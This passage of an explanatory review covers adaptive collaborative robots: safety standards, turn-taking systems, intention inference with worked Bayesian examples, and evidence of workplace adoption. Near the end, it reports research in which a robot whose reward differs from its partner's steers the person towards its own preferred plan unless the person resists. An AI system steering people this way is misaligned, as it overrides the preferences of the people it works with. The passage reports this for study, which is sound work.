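# Adaptive collaborative robots: predictability, oversight and human roles in human-robot teams

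## What is a collaborative robot, and what does it share with a person?

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot that shares a workspace with people while it is operating. The typical cobot is a jointed arm on a bench or stand that tightens screws, loads machines or holds parts within reach of the people around it. Conventional industrial robots do similar jobs behind a fence. Removing the fence saves floor space and lets a person do the dexterous part of a job while the robot does the heavy or repetitive part. It also makes the person's safety, and much of the quality of the work, depend on how the robot moves. Both are much harder to manage when the robot tracks the worker, revises its plan and responds to other machines than when it repeats one program all day.

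Writers do not agree on what a collaborative robot is. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues (2021), in *Teaming with industrial cobots*, found that many authors include any robot that operates alongside people without a fence, while others define the term by proximity or by the intention to interact physically. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, reserves the term for robots with built-in limits on power and force, according to EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work. IFR members report that customers are also unsure what a collaborative robot is, when to use one and how to make it safe.

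### From passive guides to powered arms

The word "cobot" comes from Northwestern University, where the engineers Michael Peshkin and J. Edward Colgate began a project with General Motors in 1995 on equipment for handling heavy parts. Their devices had little in common with modern cobots. *"Cobots" work with people* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1996) describes them as physically passive, meaning that the person supplied all the power to move them and the computer only steered.

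The simplest version was a single wheel that rolled freely on a flat surface, with a handle above it. A sensor in the handle measured how the person pushed. A computer-controlled motor steered the wheel, but no motor could make it roll, so the device could not start moving by itself, however badly the computer steered. In open space, the computer pointed the wheel wherever the person pushed, so the handle moved like furniture on casters. When the handle reached a boundary defined only in software, the computer turned the wheel parallel to it, and the person felt a hard, smooth wall.

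General Motors built a larger version for taking doors off newly painted car bodies, a task described in *Cobots* (Peshkin and Colgate, 1999). The panels were curved, so a door had to come off along one particular path to avoid damaging the paint. The cobot kept the worker to that path near the car, then let the worker steer freely across the walkway to the rack.

Later cobots supplied some force of their own, and "cobot" eventually became the generic term for robots that work with people, according to Northwestern University's *Twenty Years Later, Cobots Co-opt Assembly Lines* (2016). The commercial turning point came in December 2008, when Linatex, a Danish supplier of plastics and rubber, bought a UR5, a powered arm, to tend a computer-controlled machine tool and installed it beside its employees without a cage. The manufacturer's own account, Universal Robots' *UR Celebrates 10 year anniversary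 of selling the first cobot*, calls this the first sale of a cobot. That cannot be right if the Northwestern devices count as cobots, since two of them were in industrial test settings by 1999. It is easier to defend calling the UR5 the first commercially viable collaborative arm.

By 2008, the word "cobot" had nearly reversed its meaning. The 1990s cobot was built to handle a load jointly with a person and could not move on its own, whereas the 2008 arm moved under its own power and could work without sharing a load with anyone.

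### Why the application is collaborative and the robot is not

In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) does not use the terms "collaborative robot" or "collaborative operation", because only an application can be developed, verified and validated as collaborative. The American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06, made the same change, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive.

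In the second part of the standard, ISO (2025) defines an application to include the gripper or tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery as well as the arm. It does so because two applications of the same kind can carry different risks depending on what the robot handles. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. Similarly, an arm that presses gently enough to be harmless with an empty gripper may do serious damage when it holds a blade.

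The equipment that makes sharing possible can also be separate from the robot, such as a laser scanner on the floor that detects a person and triggers the stop. A conventional arm can therefore be part of a collaborative application, while an arm sold as a "cobot" may only ever be used inside a cage. Sharing can also be intermittent. EU-OSHA describes an application as collaborative if it contains at least one collaborative task, meaning a part of the robot's sequence during which the operator is inside the same safeguarded space, so a few seconds in each cycle would qualify.

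People still use "cobot" as shorthand. Adriaensen and colleagues do so while saying that they mean the application, and this does little harm as long as nobody takes the word to mean that a robot is certified as safe.

### Coexistence, cooperation and collaboration

Sharing a workspace can mean anything from ignoring each other to carrying the same object. EU-OSHA, following a scheme by Onnasch and colleagues, separates three degrees:

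- **Coexistence:** person and robot share a space but no task. An arm loads a machine tool while a worker at the next bench packs unrelated parts.
- **Cooperation:** they share a goal, but their tasks stay separate. A pick-and-place robot sets out parts, and an assembly worker uses them.
- **Collaboration:** they also divide the subtasks between them in time and space, so that each needs the other's contribution at the right moment. A worker and a robot lift a heavy component together and position it. This remains uncommon in factories.

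Other sources define these terms differently. When a person and a robot work on the same part one after the other, *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024) and *A Collaborative Robot-Assisted Manufacturing Assembly Process* (2024) call it cooperation. *Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps* (2023) calls it "synchronized" work and uses "cooperation" to mean that both are active at once on separate tasks. *Redefining End-of-Life* (2026), a study of automation for electronics remanufacturing, and the IFR's *What are cobots?* call it "sequential collaboration". The IFR uses "cooperation" for simultaneous work on a shared task, which is close to what EU-OSHA means by collaboration. The meaning of "coexistence" also varies, since the IFR applies it to separate workspaces with no fence between them.

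*Human-machine Symbiosis* (2021) notes that authors define the terms neither precisely nor uniformly, and *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) observes that many use "cooperation" and "collaboration" interchangeably although the concepts differ. A reader who sees "collaboration" in a paper's title therefore has to check whether the person and the robot shared the space, the time, the workpiece or the goal. EU-OSHA's scheme is the most useful of these for thinking about adaptation because it sorts more by how the tasks relate than by physical layout.

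### Teams, and a gearbox workstation

A human-robot team consists of one or more people and robots whose tasks depend on one another and serve a common goal. This interdependence distinguishes a team from people and robots that merely coexist. Adriaensen and colleagues give an example from the research literature in which people insert bolts into a plate while a cobot tightens them from the opposite side. The cobot can't tighten a bolt until a person has inserted it, and the person relies on the cobot to tighten the bolt so that it holds. The simplest way to manage such a dependency is turn-taking, in which one partner acts and signals that it has finished before the other begins.

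A person and a collaborative robot often depend on more than each other. In a hypothetical workstation, one person and one robot arm assemble gearboxes. The arm places a housing in a fixture and presses in the bearings. The person then fits the shafts and meshes the gears, which takes a sense of touch, and the arm puts on the cover and drives the bolts. A mobile robot brings the parts from a store, and scheduling software sets the order of jobs because the station builds several models.

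The arm cannot close a gearbox before the gears are in, and the person cannot start without parts. If the mobile robot is late, the software may swap two jobs, and the arm will then reach for a different housing even though nothing at the bench has changed. To the person at the bench, the arm, the mobile robot and the software are one system, but the field's categories divide it. IFR's *Demystifying Collaborative Industrial Robots* (2020) classes automated guided vehicles as service robots and does not cover them, and ISO excludes the hazards of mobility even when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform.

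### What an adaptive robot changes

An adaptive robot changes its timing, motion, task choice or role while it works, in response to people or other parts of the system.

Adapting its timing is the mildest way a robot can adapt. The arm at the gearbox station performs the same actions along the same paths, but it waits to fit the cover until the gears are in, or slows down when a hand comes near. If the arm adapts its motion, it performs the same action along a different path, such as carrying the cover around the worker's shoulder instead of across the front of the bench. The IFR describes this second kind of adaptation when it refers to a robot that adjusts its motion in real time to an individual worker.

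With task choice, the robot's next action is not fixed in advance. The arm might press bearings into the next housing because the person is still busy with the current one. Adriaensen and colleagues mention research in which a system distributes assembly actions between people and cobots according to workload and energy consumption.

A change of role alters who leads. *Seamless Interaction Design with Coexistence and Cooperation Modes for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) describes an assembly robot with two modes. In the first it works on its own subtasks in the shared space. In the second it follows the person's guidance, which lets the person help it recover from a failure. An algorithm estimates the person's intention from measurements of both partners' movements and switches the mode accordingly. This asks more of the worker than the other three kinds do, since a person who was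 working in parallel a moment ago is now in charge of an arm. (The paper's "cooperation mode" involves physical guidance, so its labels differ from EU-OSHA's as well.)

How much a robot shares with a person and how much it adapts can vary separately. An arm that slows for a passer-by is adapting in coexistence, while a robot lifting an object with a person can follow a fixed script. Some classifications are therefore misleading in treating adaptation as the highest level of sharing. The IFR places "responsive collaboration" above all its other levels, and *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) ranks "intention-aware collaboration" highest.

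People adapt as well. A worker who notices that the arm waits for both hands to leave the fixture may start pulling them back earlier, and the arm then moves earlier too. The person and the robot each change their behaviour in response to the other, which is called mutual adaptation.

A robot can adapt without learning. EU-OSHA describes controllers that set the robot's maximum speed according to the operator's distance. The limit changes as the operator moves, but the rule that sets it is fixed, and an engineer can read it. Other robots act on a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that comes from training on data instead of from a programmer. If training ends before installation, this rule is fixed too, but people cannot easily inspect it, so the robot's response to an unfamiliar situation may be hard to foresee. The rule itself changes only if the robot keeps learning at work, in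 which case earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Predictable to whom?

Predictability to the worker is how well a person beside the robot can anticipate its next action, while predictability to the assessor is how well an engineer can state, before use, the limits the robot will stay within. EU-OSHA's advice on power and force limiting, a safety method that permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below injury limits, calls for both without distinguishing them. Under this advice, the robot's movements should be logical and predictable for the operator, so that accidental contact is less likely, and the limits on force and pressure come from a risk assessment of the specific workplace.

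The gearbox arm can have either kind of predictability without the other. Suppose a learned policy chooses whether the arm will next press a bearing, hand over a shaft or fetch a cover. A separate safety function caps the arm's speed and force and confines it to the bench. A safety function is a control function that is built to a stated reliability because its failure would increase the risk of injury. The assessor can state the limits before the first shift because they hold whichever action the policy chooses. The worker still cannot tell which action is coming, so he or she leans the wrong way and the arm bumps into him or her without causing harm.

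Now suppose that the policy also regulates speed and force, with no separate cap, and that the station builds a single gearbox model for six weeks. The arm repeats the same sequence, and the worker soon knows every move. But the assessor has no good basis for predicting how fast the arm will move, or how much force it will apply, when a housing of a new shape arrives. Nobody should install such a station, even though the worker would see no sign of a problem during those six weeks.

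The bump in the first version causes no injury, but it can still surprise the operator. EU-OSHA wants the start and course of each movement to be visible and predictable, partly because surprises can cause stress and make the operator lose control of the work. A cap on force does not prevent such surprises.

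## How far have robots moved from taking turns to adapting?

Turn-taking minimizes surprises at the bench because each partner moves only after the other has finished. To take turns, a robot needs four things: a shared task plan, a signal that a step is finished, a way to check what its partner is doing, and a rule for choosing the next step and who performs it. At the gearbox station, the plan could be a fixed list, and the signal could be a button the worker presses once the gears are in. Adaptive robots start from the same four elements but get more of the information by observing and guessing.

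### Leonardo and the three buttons

*Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (Hoffman and Breazeal, 2004) describes a turn-taking system for Leonardo, a humanoid robot about 2.5 feet tall. Leonardo and a person worked on three buttons that lit up when pressed. The work was part of a collaboration with NASA on Robonaut, a humanoid intended to help astronauts with maintenance. Controlling Robonaut remotely exhausted even skilled operators, and over very long distances the delays could last minutes. A robot that could do its share of a job would avoid much of this.

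Leonardo's shared plan was a tree in which the task of turning the buttons on and then off split into two subtasks of three presses each. Every level had a goal, usually a state of the world such as "Button 1 is on". If the button was already lit, the robot skipped the press, and if a press failed, it tried again. Other goals only required the robot to do something once, such as touching a button, whether the button was on or off.

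At each step, the controller checked whether the current goal was already met. If not, it worked down the tree to a single action and checked whether Leonardo could perform it. If Leonardo could, it pointed to itself to offer to take the turn. If it couldn't, it looked back and forth between the button and the person and held out its arms for help. The person could accept an offer, claim the turn aloud or just press the button. If the person did nothing for a certain time, the controller treated the silence as agreement and the robot went ahead. Nobody had to divide the task in advance, because the robot offered to do whatever it could and the person could always overrule it.

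The controller monitored the goal in the same way whether Leonardo or the person was acting. Leonardo looked away from the person during its own turn, looked back to show that its turn was over, and nodded when a subtask was complete.

Hoffman and Breazeal transcribe a session in which a person and the robot Leonardo turned the buttons on together. The person then moved Button 1 out of Leonardo's reach. Leonardo gestured for help, and the person switched the button off. While Leonardo was pressing Button 2, the person pressed Button 3 without waiting for a turn. Leonardo glanced at Button 3, nodded and treated the subtask as finished. A robot following a fixed list of presses would have pressed Button 3 again and switched it back on.

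This turn-taking robot could already make small changes to its plan during work. But the evidence is a demonstration and what Hoffman and Breazeal call anecdotal experiments. The task also made the robot's job easy, because a lit button shows at once that a step has succeeded, while a badly meshed gear may look much like a good one. Leonardo could register what the person had done to the buttons, but it could not detect that the person needed help.

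### Anticipating the end of a turn

A robot that waits for a clear signal starts planning its motion only when the signal arrives, so the person then has to wait for the robot. Human scrub nurses avoid much of this delay by watching the surgeon and often preparing the next instrument before the surgeon asks.

Zhou and Wachs (2017), in *Early Prediction for Physical Human Robot Collaboration in the Operating Room*, tried to give a robotic nurse some of this ability. Twelve engineering graduate students each played the surgeon in a mock abdominal operation five times, requesting about 14 instruments per run from a human nurse. An armband, a headset and a depth camera recorded their movements, muscle activity, brain signals and sound level. A researcher then marked each request in the videos from its earliest cue, such as a shift of the torso, to its latest, such as a spoken command. The 846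 requests had a median length of about two seconds.

The researchers trained a neural network to tell whether the surgeon was still operating or had begun to request an instrument. They always tested it on a participant whose data it had not seen. They scored it with the F1 measure, which combines precision (P), the share of predicted requests that were real, with recall (R), the share of real requests that the network caught:

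F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The network reached an F1 of 0.80 using the first 30% of the action, about 0.6 seconds after the request began and 1.4 seconds before it ended. Using the whole action, it reached 0.90. If precision and recall were both 0.80, one in five predicted requests would be false and the network would miss one in five real ones. Offering an instrument at the wrong moment could well waste more time than a correct prediction saves.

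Zhou and Wachs also asked the participants to watch recordings of one another, which stopped at random moments, and judge whether the surgeon wanted an instrument. The network did better than the participants during the first 30% of the action and somewhat worse after that. The comparison slightly favours the network, because it had data from sensors on the surgeon's body and the participants had only video. The ten most informative signals came from head movement, sound and arm movement, and none from the brain recordings, so a practical version might work with simpler equipment.

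A larger problem is that the network classified segments that the researchers had already cut to begin where a request began. In a live operation, nobody marks that moment. The method also assumes that a surgeon who starts to request an instrument will not change their mind. The tests left out the robot's motion, so they do not show whether earlier prediction would shorten an operation.

A follow-up study, *Spiking Neural Networks for Early Prediction in Human Robot Collaboration* (Zhou and Wachs, 2018), used a network that models the timing of signals between neurons. It reached an F1 score of 0.683 after 10% of the action and 0.852 after half. These results also came from laboratory data, and Zhou and Wachs describe them as a step before clinical validation.

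Anticipation requires much more information about the person than Leonardo used. Leonardo needed the state of three buttons and a few spoken phrases, while the robotic nurse needed continuous measurements of the surgeon's body and hundreds of labelled examples of earlier requests.

### Changing plans, roles and neighbouring machines

Leonardo could drop steps from its plan when the person did some of the work early, but its goals stayed the same. Robots in later research could change more. Adriaensen and colleagues mention research on redistributing assembly actions according to workload, which requires an estimate of how busy each partner is and a list of what each can do. The two-mode assembly robot of 2022 also changed roles, so it had to infer whether the person wanted to lead, which is harder than inferring that a step is over.

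*Socially adaptive cognitive architecture for human-robot collaboration in industrial settings* (Freire, Guerrero-Rosado and colleagues, 2024) describes pilots that combined several kinds of adaptation for a plant that recycles electronic waste. A person and a robot arm dismantled emergency lamps, computer towers, microwaves and flat-panel displays together. The plant was too noisy for speech, so the worker communicated through a tablet and hand gestures. One set of cameras followed the worker and another the device on the bench.

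The basic interaction was still turn-taking. The designers had set the order of the steps in advance for each type of device. At each of the worker's steps, the tablet showed what to do, and the robot continued only after the worker pressed a completion button. Leonardo's rule was the opposite, that silence means agreement. Requiring confirmation seems the better default beside an industrial arm with a cutting tool.

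If one of the robot's actions failed, the tablet offered the worker three options: make the robot try again, do that step by hand, or take over the rest of the disassembly. The software recorded these choices and made the worker's usual option more prominent the next time. Roles could therefore change during a job, but only when the worker chose to change them.

The robot's distance and speed also varied from worker to worker. A camera read a code on the worker's helmet, and the software looked up how much trust in robots that person had reported. In the pilots, the arm stopped when a worker with high trust came within 0.70 metres or a worker with lower trust came within 1.70 metres. Freire and colleagues kept a minimum distance for everyone. They also made the arm move faster for workers with higher trust, and the speed changed automatically without notice. Two people at the same bench could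 therefore find that the robot behaved differently with each of them, and they might not know why.

Coordination with other equipment advanced least. When the worker waved to show that the waste tray was full, an automated vehicle took it away. In the wider design, the factory would assign work and resources to each station in real time, according to demand and available skills, but the pilots did not demonstrate this. The software would need data on the position of each vehicle, the queue of jobs and how long each worker was likely to take, as well as everything happening at the bench.

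Before the pilots, Freire and colleagues had the robot try to dismantle the devices by itself, and it failed with every one. With the new control system, a person and the robot could complete the disassembly together, but much of the improvement may have come from having a person there. The researchers reported no times, error rates or measurements of mental workload, and they say that the pilots were meant as a proof of concept.

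In one respect, the 2024 recycling robot was less flexible than Leonardo was in 2004. Leonardo could drop a step as soon as it found the goal already met, while the recycling robot followed a sequence that experts had written for each device. This is probably sensible, since a microwave has to come apart in a certain order and a mistake is more serious than failing to light a button. But it means that robots have not become steadily more adaptable with each generation. Researchers have added abilities one at a time, often in separate systems, and an industrial pilot may use only a few of them.

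### What workplaces actually use

By the usual account, most industrial cobots up to 2021 worked independently or in sequence with a person, and adaptive collaboration was found mainly in laboratories. Newer evidence is not strong, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary workplaces have changed much.

The most useful evidence comes from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on living and working conditions. In *Human–robot interaction*, Riso and Adascalitei (2024) studied seven workplaces, with fieldwork from December 2022 to April 2023. They chose sites where people interacted closely with robots and the technology had passed the pilot stage. They still classed only two as collaboration, a manufacturing plant in Lithuania and a hospital laboratory in Sweden. They classed the other five, including two warehouses with mobile shelving robots and a company with cleaning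 robots, as cooperation.

Seven cases are too few to show how common anything is, and the companies that agreed to take part were eager to share good experiences. The cutting-edge applications the researchers found during their search were still experiments or pilots, so they had to be left out.

Riso and Adascalitei also analysed a 2022 survey of about 27,000 workers in the EU. Around 3% said that in their main job they used robots that interacted with them. This is a rough upper limit on the share who used adaptive robots, since a robot can interact with a worker while following a fixed program.

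Cobots' share of the market has probably grown since then. Riso and Adascalitei cite IFR figures showing that cobots made up 7.5% of the robot market in 2021. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* puts them at nearly 12% of installations in 2024 and credits IFR, though as a secondary source it deserves some caution. Both figures include all cobots, whether an arm infers what a worker wants or loads a machine tool all day with nobody near it.

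The latest totals have the same limitation. IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and that about 5 million are now in operation. Sales of professional service robots rose by 24% to almost 250,000, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. The mobile machines that an adaptive workstation would have to coordinate with are therefore spreading quickly, but the sales figures do not show how many of them respond to a worker's behaviour beyond stopping or steering around an obstacle.

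Individual examples help a little. IFR's press photographs include eight Universal Robots arms that help form glass at Hofmann Glastechnik, one that welds at Shun Fu Enterprise, a two-person family business, and another set that screws caps onto consumer goods at Marka. The captions name customers and jobs, but they are not independent evidence because the pictures are credited to the robot's manufacturer. A robot can also often do these kinds of jobs with a fixed program.

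The photographs of humanoid robots are less informative. Captions on several, credited to Neura Robotics, describe humanoids working on a car production line, but they don't name the factory or give the number of robots or hours worked. The pictures can't show whether this was regular work or a demonstration. Until a company or customer supplies those details, it is safer to treat the production-line work as a company claim. Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*, a summary of IFR's forecast, reports pressure to prove that humanoids are efficient in real workplaces. Human shape is also a poor guide to adaptation, since a humanoid can repeat one movement all day and a plain robot arm can respond to a worker's intentions.

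Researchers can make robots adapt to people instead of just taking turns with them, but usually only one ability at a time and under favourable conditions. There is good evidence that more robots work near people, but no good evidence that many of them adapt to those people in more than a basic way.

### Why adoption is slow

Part of the explanation is cycle time, the time a station takes to complete one unit. Suppose a gearbox takes 60 seconds and the work passes between the person and the arm four times. If each change of turn involves two seconds of waiting, the station loses eight seconds, or about 13% of the cycle. Anticipation could recover some of that time, but a warning 1.4 seconds early, as in the surgical test, would save at most 2.8 seconds because only two of the four changes are from the person to the arm.

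Mistakes would reduce the saving. If the arm starts towards the housing while the worker's hands are still inside, a safety function may stop it, and both partners lose time. A cautious setting also loses time. At the recycling bench, a worker with the 1.70-metre limit would probably stop the arm more often than a colleague with the 0.70-metre limit, even if both worked in the same way. For a product that never changes, an engineer can tune a fixed sequence until little waiting is left, so adaptation can save almost nothing more. Adaptation is more likely to be worthwhile where models, parts or workers change often.

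Those conditions also make safety assessment more expensive. The engineer has to assess the whole application, so each extra thing the arm can do adds work. An arm that always drives the same bolts presents a limited set of situations. If it can also choose to fetch a cover or hand over a sharp part, the engineer has to assess those actions and the paths the arm might take, and redo some of the work when the station changes. The cost will differ greatly between sites, and the buyer pays it before the station has produced anything.

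Cheaper robots do not remove this cost. In China, average revenue per cobot fell by 7.9% in 2024 and by another 0.35% in 2025, according to the market research firm Interact Analysis in Robotics 24/7's *17.3% growth forecast for collaborative robot shipments from 2025-30*. A lower price for the arm leaves the engineering and assessment of the application largely unchanged. IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots* acknowledges that even with cobots, workers need training to make the investment pay.

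Many small companies make short runs of different products, so they might gain more from an adaptive robot than a factory that makes one product for years. But Riso and Adascalitei found that robots of all kinds are much less common in smaller firms, mainly because of the initial investment and the scale needed to recover it. Few small firms employ people who could assess an adaptive application. Liability may discourage companies of any size. In a 2020 survey that Riso and Adascalitei cite, European enterprises named it as one of their main concerns about adopting AI.

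Buyers also have little evidence of benefits to weigh against these costs. The recycling pilots are among the more complete attempts to bring adaptive collaboration into industry, but reports on them include neither the time taken to dismantle a microwave nor a comparison with the speed of two people working without a robot.

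## How does an adaptive robot decide what to do next?

Adaptation saves time only when the robot guesses correctly and early enough to act. The control software repeatedly senses the person and the work, estimates what the person intends, predicts their next action, chooses a response and observes the result, which feeds into the next round. At the gearbox station, a camera might detect the worker's hand moving towards a tray of shafts. The software would then raise its estimate of how likely the worker is to fit a shaft next, predict that the housing will be occupied for ten seconds, and send the arm to fetch a cover in the meantime. If the worker picked up a rag instead, the software would lower that estimate after the next measurements, and the arm might have to change course.

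In *Toward Adaptive Robot Behavior for Interdependent Human-Robot Teams*, Pietras, Hall and colleagues (2024) propose building this loop from separate modules. One module combines the worker's skill level, past choices and physiological data into a probability, such as the probability that the worker is very tired. Another picks a strategy to suit that probability and the next task. A behaviour tree, a branching structure of conditions and actions, then triggers the robot's action. In their example, high fatigue sets a condition named "SuggestBreak?" to true, and the robot suggests a break. If the suggestion was bad, an engineer could check the probability, the strategy and the condition in turn to find the mistake. The design is still a proposal, and in the paper's assembly example, which joins parts of a ring for jet engines, the worker starts every robot action from a screen.

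A robot may need a lot of equipment to collect a small amount of information. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* describes an experiment in which a person aligned four pairs of electrical connectors in any order, and a robot arm pushed each pair together. Two depth cameras covered the bench because a hand or the robot arm often blocked one camera's view. Software located the person's joints in the images and tracked the right wrist 30 times a second, while a sensor in the robot arm measured force 500 times a second. The robot inferred the person's intentions from only the wrist's position and the force of contact. It could not tell whether a pair had joined properly, so the person had to inspect each one.

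### From a moving hand to a probable goal

People reaching for something usually take a fairly direct route. If a hand has already gone well out of its way for one object but not for another, the second object is the more likely goal. Bayesian goal inference turns this idea into a probability:

P(G | path) ∝ P(G) × exp(−β × extra(G))

P(G) is the prior, the probability of goal G before the hand moves. extra(G) is the length of the detour the hand would have made if G were the goal. To find it, the software adds the distance travelled so far to the shortest remaining distance to G, then subtracts the shortest distance from the starting point to G. The symbol ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

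*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) gives this formula with path length as the cost and credits it to *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). In that earlier work, the observer is a person guessing what a robot is about to do, and the speed of the guess measures the robot's legibility. *Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses the same comparison of routes to predict a person's goal instead.

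The weight β sets how much a detour counts as evidence against a goal. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, call a similar weight a rationality index. The robot learns nothing from the person's movement if the weight is zero, and assumes that the person almost always moves in the best way for their goal if it is very high.

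Suppose that the gearbox worker is equally likely to want a shaft or a bolt. Each tray is 0.6 metres from where the hand started. The hand has travelled 0.4 metres and is now 0.3 metres from the shafts and 0.5 metres from the bolts. The extra length is therefore 0.1 metres for the shafts (0.4 + 0.3 − 0.6) and 0.3 metres for the bolts (0.4 + 0.5 − 0.6). With a weight of 10 per metre, the calculation is:

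- **Shafts:** exp(−10 × 0.1) = exp(−1) ≈ 0.368
- **Bolts:** exp(−10 × 0.3) = exp(−3) ≈ 0.050
- **Probability of shafts:** 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.050) ≈ 0.88

A robot that acts when the probability reaches 0.8 would now start its response, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would wait. With equal priors and this weight, the probability passes 0.8 when the difference between the two detours reaches about 14 centimetres, and 0.9 at about 22 centimetres, so the more cautious robot needs to watch more of the movement.

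The result depends heavily on numbers that an engineer has to supply. If the weight were 5 instead of 10, the same movement would give a probability of 0.73. If the worker took a bolt at this stage three times out of four, the prior would lower the probability of shafts to 0.71. Either change would make both robots wait.

### Choosing when to act

One way to set the threshold is to compare the time a right guess saves with the time a wrong guess loses. If acting early saves two seconds when the guess is right and loses eight when it is wrong, the robot breaks even when the guess has a probability of 8 / (8 + 2), or 0.8, of being right. If a wrong guess loses 18 seconds, perhaps because the arm stops and somebody has to restart it, the break-even probability is 0.9. This calculation covers only time, so a separate safety function has to protect the worker from injury whatever the robot guesses.

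The probability can also be high only briefly, as when a hand crosses over a part on its way to something else, so the connector robot also checked how long it stayed high. The robot treated the person as working on a pair only after the probability had stayed above 0.8 for at least two seconds, and it treated the alignment as finished when the probability fell below 0.25. It offered itself for hand guidance only after the probability had stayed above 0.9 for more than half a second. It then moved towards the person's wrist but kept checking where the hand was going. If the probability that the hand was heading elsewhere stayed above 0.8 for more than a second, the robot went back to its own work.

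A waiting period like this uses up some of the time that inference is supposed to save. Two seconds is longer than the 1.4-second head start that Zhou and Wachs's network provided in the surgical test. The wait was tolerable with the connectors because the robot had to wait for the person to finish aligning a pair anyway.

The software also has to allow for people changing their minds. The connector robot's model gave an intention a 99% chance of lasting until the next measurement, a thirtieth of a second later, and spread the remaining 1% over the alternatives. That adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of a change within a second. Without this allowance, a long run of evidence for one goal could make the robot very slow to detect a new one.

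A harder problem is that the robot considers only the goals on a fixed list. In the worked example, the probabilities for the two trays add up to 1, so when a worker reaches between them to scratch an arm, the robot still infers that the worker wants a shaft or a bolt. The connector robot had the same kind of list. *TanCRAFT* (Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by adding a category for movements that are uncertain or will not end in a placement.

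Their system has no robot arm, but it shows how prediction can do more than identify a person's goal. People assembled shapes from seven flat puzzle pieces in any order. The system tracked the pieces with an overhead camera, predicted where the person would place the piece in their hand, and checked whether that part of the shape still needed a piece of that type. It gave a warning only if its confidence that the placement would be wrong passed a threshold. People made significantly fewer mistakes with these warnings than with warnings given after a mistake or no warnings, and they also finished fastest on average. A robot could use the same prediction to hold back a part, although people can ignore a mistaken warning much more easily than an arm in their way.

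### What inference gained in experiments

Liu and colleagues ran an early test of whether goal inference helps a team. Participants recruited online controlled a cartoon figure on a screen and worked with a simulated robot to complete five or six tasks as quickly as possible. Either partner could do some of the tasks alone, while others needed both partners at the same spot. The analysis covered 196 people, each of whom played 45 rounds with three versions of the robot:

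- **Fixed:** it planned once and changed the plan only if the plan became impossible.
- **Reactive:** it made a new plan each time the person reached a goal.
- **Predictive:** it made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half of the participants, the predictive robot received the person's choice as soon as the person clicked on it. For the other half, it had to infer the choice from the figure's movement. In both cases, it then worked out the quickest way to divide the remaining tasks, taking that choice as the person's next task. This assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan from then on. People often don't, but the robot could recover by planning again.

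The reactive robot's rounds were 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed robot's. Compared with the reactive robot, the robot with perfect knowledge of the person's goal was 0.69 seconds faster, and the robot that inferred the goal was 0.47 seconds faster. The inferring robot therefore kept about two thirds of the benefit of perfect knowledge, even though it was wrong about the goal in 27% of time steps. Participants also rated it 0.91 points above the reactive robot on a seven-point scale covering qualities such as trust and fluency.

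These savings are small, and the setting was favourable. Participants chose only the destination, and the software drew the path. Liu and colleagues made the path curved so that the robot could make mistakes, but it still wasn't a person's arm movement. A mistake only made the robot's trip across a screen slightly longer. Liu and colleagues also point out that adaptation may not help in factories that schedule and divide the work in advance.

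The connector study tested inference on a real arm with ten participants, and the results were more mixed. The adaptive robot took 167 seconds on average to complete the task, compared with 64 seconds when people guided the arm by hand throughout. A robot that worked alongside the person but offered no way to correct failures took 103 seconds and left an average of 1.84 failed connections, while the other versions left none. The adaptive robot did reduce people's effort. They applied about 1 newton of force on average, compared with more than 9 when they guided the arm throughout.

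The adaptive robot also mistook other movements for requests for guidance nearly once per trial. The extra check helped it recover. In trials with at least one such mistake, the robot took 178 seconds with the check and 202 without it. Participants gave the checking version the highest ratings for satisfaction and trust, but one felt unsafe because the arm sometimes avoided people and sometimes approached them. So goal inference can work on a physical robot and people may like the result, but this study provides no evidence that it would make factory work faster.

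### When the person adapts as well

A robot that infers a person's goal can also change that goal by how it responds. When Mokhtar and colleagues trained the part of their system that estimates where a person will put a piece, they left out the sessions with predictive warnings because a warned person might put the piece somewhere else. A robot that works beside the same person all day can't exclude its own influence in this way.

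*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) treats joint work as a two-player game. The robot looks for the way of acting that gives the highest total reward, averaged over what the person might do. If the robot takes the person's preferences as its own reward, it does best by learning and following them. If it has information that the person lacks, it may do better by steering the person towards another way of doing the job.

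Nikolaidis and colleagues use a bounded-memory model to predict whether steering will work. In this model, people remember only the last few steps of the interaction. They infer from those steps which joint plan the robot is following, and then switch to that plan with a certain probability, called their adaptability. Limiting the memory is realistic and keeps the calculation manageable, since the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

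The robot has to learn how adaptable a new partner is by acting and watching the response. In one experiment, a person used a joystick to direct an assistive arm towards one of two bottles. The person preferred the left bottle, while the robot's reward favoured the right one. The arm first moved straight ahead, which committed it to neither bottle. If the person kept pushing left, the robot inferred that the person was unlikely to adapt and went left. If the person's inputs started to follow the arm, it went right.

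A simplified case shows when the robot should give way. Suppose a person and a robot are carrying a table and disagree about which way to turn it. The robot's way saves 10 seconds if the person goes along, but if the person refuses, they lose 4 seconds pulling against each other. The robot starts by treating two values of the person's adaptability, 0.8 and 0.2, as equally likely.

| Refusals so far | Probability that adaptability is 0.8 | Chance that the person follows | Expected saving from insisting |
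|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 seconds |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.5 seconds |
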